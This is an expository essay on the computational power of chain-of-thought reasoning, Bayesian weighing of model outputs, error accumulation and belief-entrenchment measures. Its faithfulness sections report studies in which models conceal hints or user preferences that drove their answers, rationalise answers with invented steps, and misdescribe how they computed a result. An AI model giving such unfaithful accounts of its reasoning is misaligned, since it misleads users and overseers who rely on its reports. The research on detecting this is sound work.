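Each new row depends only on the row before it and one instruction, so the model can easily produce it in a single pass. Without writing out the rows, the model has to combine the instructions inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring instructions into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand instructions. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. If every instruction were "move the last to the front", the model could take a shortcut by counting the instructions and finding the remainder after dividing by 5. When the order of the instructions matters, no known shortcut works for lists of every length.

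### What the theorems establish

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove how a transformer's power depends on the length of its chain of thought. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Length of chain | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count |
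| About log n | At most what a computer can do with working memory of about log n |
| About n | At least whatever a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the block puzzle |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs that a chain helps are for an idealised transformer, which spreads its attention equally over the positions it selects, has numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, and uses a slightly unusual form of normalisation. The claim that a single pass cannot solve long block puzzles also depends on a widely accepted conjecture that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute some things outside TC⁰.

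In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for transformers with fixed precision. With T written tokens, such a model can evaluate any circuit of T logic gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. Without these tokens, it cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine permutations of five objects, the general form of the block puzzle. Models without a chain mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from in training, the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. Models with a chain still did much better than these on the serial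 problems.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, criticise the idealisations in earlier proofs. They obtain comparable results for ordinary attention and realistic rounding, but their models need more and wider layers as the text gets longer. In their experiments, small transformers learned to solve Sudokus by systematic search. Models that periodically summarised their progress and dropped the earlier text solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that used one unbroken chain of reasoning failed beyond a certain length. Larger models handled long chains better, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

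*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes another bottleneck, the amount of information that a model can move between parts of the text in one pass. Given enough reasoning tokens, any problem that a computer can solve breaks down into steps that each move only a fixed amount of information.

These proofs of what a transformer can do show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Multiplication, for example, is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle produce the middle digit of a twenty-digit product in one pass, but a model that needs a chain of thought to find that digit has not learned to do so.

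### What happens when researchers erase the chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that when someone replaces a trained model's finished chain of reasoning with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the best that any circuit of fixed depth achieves on the task. Filler tokens let the model do more work in parallel but add no sequential steps.

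Researchers tested small transformers on lists of permutations drawn from a set of 60, where guessing is right one time in 60, or 0.0167. Transformers trained to write out each intermediate result had an accuracy of 1.000 on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced this chain of intermediate results with filler, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Transformers trained without a chain could follow about the first 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. Transformers whose chains recorded only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

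The evidence from larger models is less clear. Qwen3-32B solved 62 per cent of lists of four permutations when it wrote out its reasoning and at most 3 per cent with filler. But without written reasoning it did just as badly on permutations whose order doesn't matter, for which a single pass could be enough. Its failure may therefore reflect what it has learned to do in one pass, so it doesn't establish a limit on what a transformer of its size could do.

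On competition problems from AIME 2024, erasing Qwen3-32B's chain of thought lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points. Some of that loss occurs because the chain usually states the answer before it ends. When He et al. kept only the first half of each chain, the model answered 33 per cent of the problems correctly, and the right answer had already appeared in 38 per cent of the half-chains. The experiment shows that the model depends on the text it has written, but it does not show that the model needed every step.

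V-information can measure what the chain adds. Let V be the set of predictions that a transformer can make in one pass. The result of composing a long list of permutations from the set of 60 has an entropy of log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The list contains all 5.9 bits in Shannon's sense, but if the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a transformer can use almost none of them in one pass. After a correct chain, it can use all of them.

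### Thinking, tools and chance

A model with tools often mixes computation with new evidence. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the result could depend on a fact that the question and the model's weights don't determine.

| What the model does | What this adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a chain of thought | Computation | It works out a digit of a product |
| Runs code on the numbers in the question | Computation done elsewhere | A program returns the same digit |
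| Samples another chain at random | Variation | It takes a different route to the digit |
| Searches the web | Often new evidence | It finds the pupil's earlier homework |
| Measures something or asks someone | New evidence | The pupil answers 3² |

A tool's name doesn't always show whether it returns a calculation or evidence about the world. A search for a digit of pi returns the result of somebody else's calculation, while a program that reads a thermometer returns evidence about the weather. Even when a program only calculates, the model reading its output didn't do the calculation itself and has to consider how reliable the program is. Anyone who reads a result off one of Hacking's soap films likewise has to consider how reliable the film is.

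Random sampling can help a model find an answer, but it is not a source of information. Suppose a model tries random divisors of 8,633 and picks 89. Dividing by 89 proves that the number is composite, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. The random choice only determined which division to try. Finzi and colleagues add that computers usually sample with pseudorandom numbers, so even a randomly sampled chain of reasoning is a deterministic calculation from a starting seed.

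The proof that a chain of thought adds no Shannon information applies to someone who already has both the question and the model's weights. Most readers don't have the weights, or couldn't work out what facts the weights store. They can still learn something new about the world from a chain written without tools, because the model may recall something from its training text that they have never read.

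## What a model's reasoning tells someone who did not do it

Someone who reads a model's answer without following its reasoning has made an observation, which she can weigh using the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 in a mathematical claim and asks a model whether it is true. The model answers "true" for 90 per cent of true claims of this kind and 15 per cent of false ones, so a "true" answer has a likelihood ratio of 6. It raises her odds from 3:7 to 18:7, a credence of 0.72. If the model answers "false", the likelihood ratio is 10/85 and her credence falls to about 0.05.

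### Where the two rates come from

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which claims count as "claims of this kind". Suppose the researchers who measured those rates took half of the true claims and half of the false ones from textbooks, and the rest from current research.

| Source of the claim | Model calls true claims "true" | Model calls false claims "true" | Likelihood ratio | Credence after "true" |
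|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 99% | 3% | 33 | 0.93 |
| Current research | 81% | 27% | 3 | 0.56 |
| Both together | 90% | 15% | 6 | 0.72 |

If her claim comes from current research, 0.72 is too high. She could look for a still narrower class, such as research claims about knots, but it would contain fewer tested claims. There is no formula for choosing the right class, so she has to judge which differences between claims affect the model's accuracy, and stop narrowing when too few tested claims remain to estimate it.

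The way she asks the question matters too. Suppose she tells the model that she believes the claim, and half of the time it simply agrees with her. It then answers "true" for 95 per cent of true claims and 57.5 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.65, and her credence rises only to 0.41.

For some procedures, mathematicians can prove the rates. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime by trying it against smaller numbers chosen at random. A prime passes every trial, and a composite number passes each with a probability of at most 1/4, so ten passes have a likelihood ratio of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. A random 500-digit number has about 1 chance in 1,150 of being prime, and after ten passes the odds that it is prime are at least 900 to 1. Nobody has proved such a bound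 for a language model. Its rates are measured on claims that are already settled, but an onlooker usually wants to ask about unsettled ones.

Easwaran also points out that these calculations depend on some solution to the problem of logical omniscience, such as Garber's small language or Gaifman's limited list of sentences.

### Relying on reasoning one has not followed

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, David Hume held that people should treat even their own proofs somewhat as an onlooker would. The rules of arithmetic are infallible, but people apply them fallibly, so anyone who finishes a long demonstration has to consider how often such demonstrations have gone wrong. A mathematician grows more confident each time he runs over a proof, more confident still when his friends approve it, and most confident when the learned world accepts it. Merchants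 don't rely on a clerk's skill alone but also arrange their accounts for extra security. Hume could find no length at which a sum stops being certain and becomes only probable, since a long sum can be shortened gradually until only two numbers remain. If every single addition were certain, the total would be certain too. He concluded that all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

Hume then argued that a person's estimate of her own reliability is also fallible, so she should discount her belief again, then discount it for the fallibility of the second estimate, and so on until no belief remains. He thought that nobody could accept this conclusion, and he used that to argue that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

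The regress fails, however, because an endless series of reductions can leave most of a quantity intact. Reductions of 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on forever leave 89 per cent of the original. Doubt about reliability also doesn't always lower a credence. An onlooker who thinks it equally likely that a model is right 85 or 95 per cent of the time should expect it to be right 90 per cent of the time, just as if she were sure of that figure. Hume was still right in his first step, that a conclusion deserves a lower credence when it comes from a fallible process. How much lower should be judged from the record of the process.

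In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to a check of 1,834 graphs, or networks of points and lines, which took a supercomputer over a month. Mathematicians had to decide whether to rely on reasoning that nobody could follow. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes the debate that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. Because this is a claim about a piece of equipment, which pure reasoning cannot establish, he concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, much as they would know a minimal surface from one of Hacking's soap films.

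Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. In the middle of a long proof, a mathematician may remember that she proved a lemma that morning. She doesn't test her memory before relying on it, and her published paper contains no premise about her memory. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, and Burge held that she is entitled to do so unless she has grounds for doubt. He thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did exactly what they would have done by hand, only faster. On this view, they had the deduction itself, and the computer served as an extension of their minds.

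Burge had earlier made a similar claim about testimony. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that Burge compared hearing a claim from another person to remembering a step in a proof. He thought both preserve a belief and its support without adding anything. He later gave up part of this position, deciding, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, that knowledge from testimony is always at least slightly empirical because the hearer has to perceive the words. The same reasoning seems to apply to anyone who reads a printout, so it also weakens his case about computers.

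Even in 1998, Burge set a limit with the example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. A good track record gives others inductive grounds for believing the genius, but they do not share in the reasoning. Duede and Davey put language models and other neural networks in the same category. In their example, a network learns to tell which graphs are four-colourable, makes no mistakes in testing, and then classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as colourable in about a minute. Since nobody knows what procedure the network follows, the result strongly supports the theorem but does not give anyone the kind of knowledge that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey want the machine to write out a formal proof that a transparent program can check.

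An onlooker who has to settle on a credence can set aside much of this dispute. Burge's entitlement lasts only while she has no reason for doubt, and published error rates give anyone who has seen them a reason to doubt a model. She then needs the likelihood ratio whether Burge or Tymoczko is right. But transparency has a practical benefit that neither stressed. Someone who understands a program's procedure can see that it will work on the 1,834 graphs as well as on the test graphs. With the opaque network, she has to assume that the new graphs resemble the old ones in whatever respects affect its accuracy. Understanding the procedure therefore largely solves the problem of choosing a class.

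### Getting the deduction itself

A bare answer gives the onlooker only a report that a deduction exists. If the model also writes out its steps, she may be able to acquire the deduction itself. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if considering its steps is enough to convince an expert, whether or not she trusts whoever wrote them. He uses this to explain why mathematicians publish long and incomplete proofs but reject Miller–Rabin tests, even though the tests may be less likely to mislead. A list of ten numbers for which a candidate prime passed the test convinces a reader only if she believes that somebody chose them at random, because a dishonest author could search for ten numbers for which a composite passes.

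As David Corfield has observed, an outsider who asks a mathematician whether a result is safe gains little from hearing how the mathematician became confident. Another specialist may know that this mathematician's guesses are often wrong but his proofs are usually right, so she would want to see the steps. A language model's record is similarly mixed and differs from task to task, so its written derivation can be far more useful to a competent reader than its verdict.

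In practice most readers check some steps and trust the rest. Suppose the onlooker with a credence of 0.72 goes through the model's derivation and finds no mistake. Suppose she finds a mistake in 80 per cent of derivations of false claims, and thinks she has found one in 10 per cent of derivations of true claims. Finding no mistake then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and raises her credence to 0.92. Her credence stays below 1 because, as De Toffoli (2024) puts it in *Proofs for a Price*, proofs "do not wear their correctness on their sleeve", and the people who check them are fallible. Even a reader who has followed every step has to allow for her own mistakes, as Hume advised.

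A reader who acquires the deduction also gains more than confidence in its conclusion. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that correctly decides every mathematical claim. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Someone who consults the oracle can be certain of a theorem and still have no idea how to prove the next one. Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. This seems too strong where people need only the result, for example to know whether a bridge will stand, but a report of the result does leave out the methods and concepts a reader could use in other proofs.

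### How errors accumulate over a long derivation

Hume's remark about long sums can be expressed arithmetically. If each step has a 0.995 probability of being correct, and errors are independent, the probability that n steps contain no error is 0.995ⁿ. If the reasoner also catches and repairs 90 per cent of its errors, errors remain in only 0.05 per cent of steps.

| Steps | No error, without corrections | No error left, if 90% are caught |
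|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Without corrections, a derivation of about 140 steps has an even chance of containing a mistake. In long derivations, being able to catch errors therefore helps more than making slightly fewer of them.

These figures give the probability that the derivation has no flaw, which is usually lower than the probability that its conclusion is true. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe offered a proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine. The proof was flawed, although the theorem is true. Percy Heawood, who found the gap, used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts this episode, which shows that other mathematicians could reuse parts of a flawed proof. *Transferable and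 Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) uses a stricter standard, calling a proof fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes.

A flawed derivation can still reach a true conclusion, partly because people mostly try to prove claims they already have some reason to believe. The conclusion may also not depend on the faulty step, or a later step may silently correct it. Suppose a 200-step derivation without corrections has a 0.37 probability of being flawless, and 40 per cent of flawed derivations end in a true conclusion. The probability that its conclusion is true is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.62. A reader who finds a mistake in an argument should normally return to roughly the credence she had before she saw the argument, not to 0.

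*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measured how often one mistake spoils the answer. The study took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the final answer was wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning problems. If natural errors behaved like these planted ones, a 200-step derivation with an error rate of 0.5 per cent per step would have a probability of 0.96, 0.80 or 0.66 of avoiding a spoiled answer, depending on the type of task, compared with 0.37 if every error spoiled the answer. The first three figures are probably too high for a long proof, where many later steps may build on the faulty one.

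Errors are not independent either. A derivation of two hundred steps with an error rate of 0.5 per cent per step contains one error on average. If errors come in batches of ten, because a model that misreads a definition goes wrong wherever the definition comes up, the probability of a flawless derivation is 0.90 with the same error rate per step. But these errors are also harder to catch, because a model that rechecks its work with the same misreading will approve every faulty step.

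A proof can be a network of claims rather than a single chain of steps. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) treats proofs this way to examine how people come to believe long ones, using 48 machine-aided proofs and five constructed by hand, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. A lemma can gain support from the correct results that follow from it as well as from the steps that lead to it. Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps ignores this support and makes a well-connected proof look less reliable than it is.

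### Whether the model uses what it writes

A model's written steps are faithful to the degree that they report what produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements: each step should make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps and not on something else, the text should include every important cause, and the steps should meet the standards of good reasoning. On the last requirement, Barez and colleagues allow that a model may honestly report bad reasoning. A faithful text need not describe every operation inside the network, just as a person can explain a decision without describing her neurons.

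Researchers can test the first two requirements by altering the text of the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. Paraphrasing would have destroyed any information hidden in the models' choice of words, but such information seemed to contribute little to their accuracy. A companion study, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), found that models often needed only a small part of their reasoning to reach the same answer. They depended more on the text when they had to break a question into smaller questions and answer those first.

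The newer experiments suggest that task difficulty explains much of this variation. In Jia and Mu's arithmetic test, Gemma reached the right answer despite the false step in 94.5 per cent of cases, with hardly any sign that it had detected the error. On harder, multi-step arithmetic, the same kind of numerical change made 64.5 per cent of answers wrong. This fits the theorems that limit how much sequential work a transformer can do in one pass.

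A right answer after tampering can also mean that the model read the text closely, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu found it hard to tell this apart from ignoring the text. The model they used to classify responses judged between 4 and 89 per cent of recoveries across all tasks to be silent, depending on its instructions. Their rates for spoiled answers are therefore more reliable than their split between ignoring and correcting, which is not solid. Planted errors spread less often in their third test model, which had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and newer reasoning models may correct themselves much more than Gemma did.

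In forecasting, a model often reaches its answer before it reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's usual answers with those it gave when forced to answer immediately. They matched on 67 per cent of the test questions. On the rest, the reasoning or chance variation between runs changed the answer. Even where the answers matched, reasoning often concentrated the model's probability on the leading candidate, so the model may have been using it to weigh the alternatives and not just to justify a choice already made.

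### Hints that go unmentioned

Models most clearly fail the third requirement, that the text include every important cause. In a 2023 study summarised by Barez and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for whichever answer they had picked.

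Two years later, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason. They added hints to questions, such as a statement that the answer is C, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Chains without an acknowledgement were longer on average than those with one, so a long explanation is not a sign of candour.

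*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint in 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged hints based on somebody's stated opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases, so someone who has told a model her opinion cannot rely on its reasoning to show whether that opinion influenced the answer.

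Someone who reads only a model's final answer misses most of the acknowledgements in its reasoning. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and it appeared nowhere in 11.8 per cent.

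These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. A keyword search counts a chain of thought as acknowledging a hint even if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points, and for hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable degree of it dangerous. The objection to the test is strong when a hint only tips the balance between answers the model has honestly compared, but weak when the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint and presents its argument as the whole reason.

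Hints can also be indirect. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on 5,100 samples containing text that revealed the user's preference. All 15 were less likely to disclose that they were following the preference when it came from a tool's output than when the user had written it. They were also less likely to disclose this when they had to infer the preference. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's open models less often followed preferences without disclosing it, but the extra effort didn't consistently help the other models. Agents read a great deal of tool output, so their users face the condition in which disclosure is less likely.

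A model's written reasoning can differ from what caused its answer even when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases in which a model answers "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with an argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a tendency to say "yes" explains the two answers better than either argument does. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple programs called probes to read a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a second model did after reading the entire chain of thought.

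### An argument to check or a report to trust

Someone reading a model's reasoning transcript can use it in two ways. She can treat it as an argument and check its steps, in which case its origin doesn't matter. She can also treat it as an explanation of why the model gave its answer, but then it is useful only to the extent that it is faithful to what caused the answer.

The same text can be a poor report of how a model reached its answer and a good argument for that answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a look-up table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. As Barez and colleagues note, this account leaves out the look-up table, so it is a poor report. It is still a good argument that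 the answer is 95. In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it worked backwards from the hint, inventing a cosine value of 0.8 to make the result 4. That text also fails as a report, but a reader who recalculates the cosine can reject it as an argument without knowing about the hint.

Unfaithful text is not especially likely to lead to wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link across models and datasets between a measure of overall unfaithfulness and wrong answers, though one component of the measure was higher for one model's wrong answers on all three datasets. Someone who cares only whether the answer is right is better off checking the steps than checking whether the text is faithful.

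However, a transcript rarely contains only argument. If a model writes that a certain paper proved a lemma, or that its program returned 7, the reader cannot confirm it by logic alone. Such statements are testimony, and she has to check them independently or assign each its own likelihood ratio.

The origin of an argument also matters when the argument is not deductive. A valid proof from true premises has a true conclusion, even if the model wrote it to please somebody. But a case for a medical diagnosis can mislead even when every sentence is true, because the writer may have left out findings that point the other way. If the model would have written an equally persuasive case for whichever diagnosis the doctor mentioned first, its case has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The reader can protect herself by asking for the best case against the diagnosis or by checking the records.

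Many researchers assume, without checking, that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on that assumption.

A model's report of what caused its answer can still be some evidence, and acknowledgement rates help to estimate how much. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that her suggestion did or did not change a model's answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention the suggestion. Suppose also that when a suggestion has no effect, the reasoning still mentions it as an influence 5 per cent of the time. If the reasoning acknowledges real influence 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.95 and lowers her credence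 that the suggestion mattered only from 0.5 to 0.44. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of 89.9 per cent, the omission would lower it to 0.10. She can often find out more directly by removing the suggestion and asking again several times in new conversations.

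## Whether reasoning moves a model's confidence in the right way

An observer can also test a chain of thought without knowing whether it is faithful or whether the answer is right, by recording the model's confidence in many claims before and after it reasons about them. If the claims that start at 0.6 end at 0.8 on average, something is wrong, because if that rise was predictable, the model's confidence should have been 0.8 at the start.

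### Why a foreseeable change of mind is a mistake

The martingale property, which a logical inductor's prices come to satisfy in the long run, is the requirement that the credence one expects to have later equals the credence one has now. It follows from conditionalization. Suppose that an inquiry will produce exactly one of the results e1 to ek. The expected later credence in h is then

P(e1) × P(h | e1) + … + P(ek) × P(h | ek)

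= P(h and e1) + … + P(h and ek) = P(h)

The first step uses the definition of conditional credence, and the second adds up the credences for all the ways h can be true. This is why the two branches of Garber's table average to the credence he started from.

The results can come from calculation as well as observation. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a mathematical claim and expects a calculation to raise it to 0.8 on average. Today she will sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Tomorrow she will buy it back for whatever she then thinks it is worth, which she expects to be $80. She therefore expects to lose $20, which she can avoid by raising her credence to 0.8 now.

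The property requires only that the average change in credence be zero. Someone with a credence of 0.9 who is about to do a decisive calculation will probably become more confident. Her credence has a 90 per cent chance of rising by 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of falling by 0.9, so the average change is zero.

The rule that reasoning should not change a model's confidence in a predictable direction applies only to a fixed claim, not to whichever answer the model currently prefers. Before a model multiplies two twenty-digit numbers, it should give each possible value of a middle digit a probability of about 0.1, and afterwards it should give one value a probability close to 1. Its confidence in its preferred answer predictably rises. But its confidence that the digit is 7 has a one in ten chance of rising to about 1 and a nine in ten chance of falling to about 0, so the expected confidence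 stays at about 0.1. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether this particular answer is right. "My final answer will be right" is a fixed claim, so a model that expects to solve 70 per cent of a set of problems should finish them with an average confidence of 0.7.

### A test for belief entrenchment

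*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned the property into a test for chains of thought. The test covered six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1) and three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

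Because models often misreport their own confidence, a judge model, GPT-4o, read each transcript and assigned a probability after every step. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × belief before the change + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, M is 0. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The score describes a single step, so the effect of a small M can build up over several steps. If M is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 between the beliefs on two questions grows to 0.22 on average after one step. If the slope stays the same, the gap reaches about 0.39 after seven steps.

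| Questions | Average score with chain of thought | Did more entrenched settings predict worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | Yes |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | There are no right answers to compare with |
| Paper review | 0.086 | No |

Six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts gave 54 chain-of-thought settings. The score was positive in 51 of them, significantly so in 48. The three negative scores all came from paper review, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for what it already believed, which is an odd result for a measure of entrenchment. The average of 0.086 for paper review ignores the minus signs on these scores, and including them lowers it to 0.057.

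A prompt that told the models to be critical of their first opinion made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with it, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.082 with the prompt to stick to existing beliefs, and the margins of error overlap. The prompts mattered more in forecasting alone, where the chain-of-thought averages were 0.018, 0.031 and 0.062, in the same order. He and colleagues also had models debate copies of themselves. None of the 18 debate scores in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but in paper review the debates averaged 0.143, higher than chain of thought.

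To measure accuracy, He and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Forecasting settings with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. In paper review, He and colleagues found no link between Martingale Score and accuracy, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers.

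### A timid start can look like a stubborn finish

The martingale property concerns what a reasoner expects according to its own credences, while a regression measures what happened on average across many questions. The two match only if the reasoner's initial credences were accurate. Two models that both move from 0.6 to 0.8 on some claims and from 0.4 to 0.2 on an equal number of others have the same Martingale Score over the whole chain of reasoning.

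| | Share true among claims that start at 0.6 | Share true among claims that start at 0.4 | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first guesses were too timid | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The first guesses were calibrated | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Reasoning improved the first model's beliefs but made the second model's beliefs worse than always answering 0.5. The first model made its mistake before reasoning, and the second made its mistake while reasoning.

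The example reflects a general connection with calibration. If a model is calibrated at the start, 60 per cent of the claims to which it first gives 0.6 are true. If its final confidence is also calibrated within this group, the final figures average 0.6 too, so the average change is zero. A score that really differs from zero therefore means that the model was miscalibrated at the start, at the end or both, and we need the right answers to tell which.

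In forecasting, the Brier scores suggest that the reasoning was at fault in the more entrenched settings. But He and colleagues also found that belief changes tended slightly towards the truth overall, so even a somewhat entrenched chain of thought can improve a belief. ChangeMyView had the highest entrenchment scores, but its questions have no answers to check against, so we can't tell whether overly cautious initial beliefs or bad reasoning caused them.

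### Whose belief the score measures

The judge in this experiment was told to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", not to estimate what the reasoning model believed. If the judge counted each new paragraph of a one-sided argument as further support, the score would be positive even if the model had settled its view in the first line.

The judge also received all the steps of a transcript at once and was told to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. If it didn't fully ignore the ending, its probabilities would show entrenchment where there was none. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on every question and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 equally often. A judge that has seen the endings might put the starts at 0.52 and 0.48 respectively, and the starting belief would then seem to predict the change. He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's probabilities against those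 of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. These correlations make random error less of a concern, but the other judges did the same task and could share the same bias. Giving the judge one step at a time would remove this bias.

Random error pushes the score the other way, as Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. If the judge happens to rate a starting belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a change of mind. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the expected score is

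M = −(variance of the error) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the error)

If the true beliefs have a variance of 0.09 and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.01, the bias in the score is −0.1. Akke and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.8 to search for bugs when it found this bias, but the correction it proposed was incomplete. Their own correction predicts each change in belief from the rating one step before the change begins, because the error in that rating affects neither the start nor the end of the change. In a simulation of a rational agent with noisy ratings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002.

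Independent errors in the judge's ratings would have made He and colleagues underestimate entrenchment. But a judge that overrates a claim at one step may also overrate it at the next, and such errors mostly cancel out of the measured change in belief. Without a rerun that separates these effects, the positive scores are good evidence that the judge's beliefs moved predictably, but weaker evidence of how predictably the models' own beliefs moved.

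The study by He and colleagues included only one model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, DeepSeek R1. It was significantly less entrenched than the others, and its changes in confidence were more likely to be towards the truth. Nearly all the leading models of late 2026 have had this kind of training, so the study's averages may describe an older generation of models.

### Different mistakes with new data

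Akke and colleagues tested five frontier models on a task in which the models do receive evidence as they work. A model had to find the best combination in a large set, such as the ingredients and temperature of a chemical reaction, by choosing experiments in batches and seeing the results. After each batch, a judge read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to belong to the best combination.

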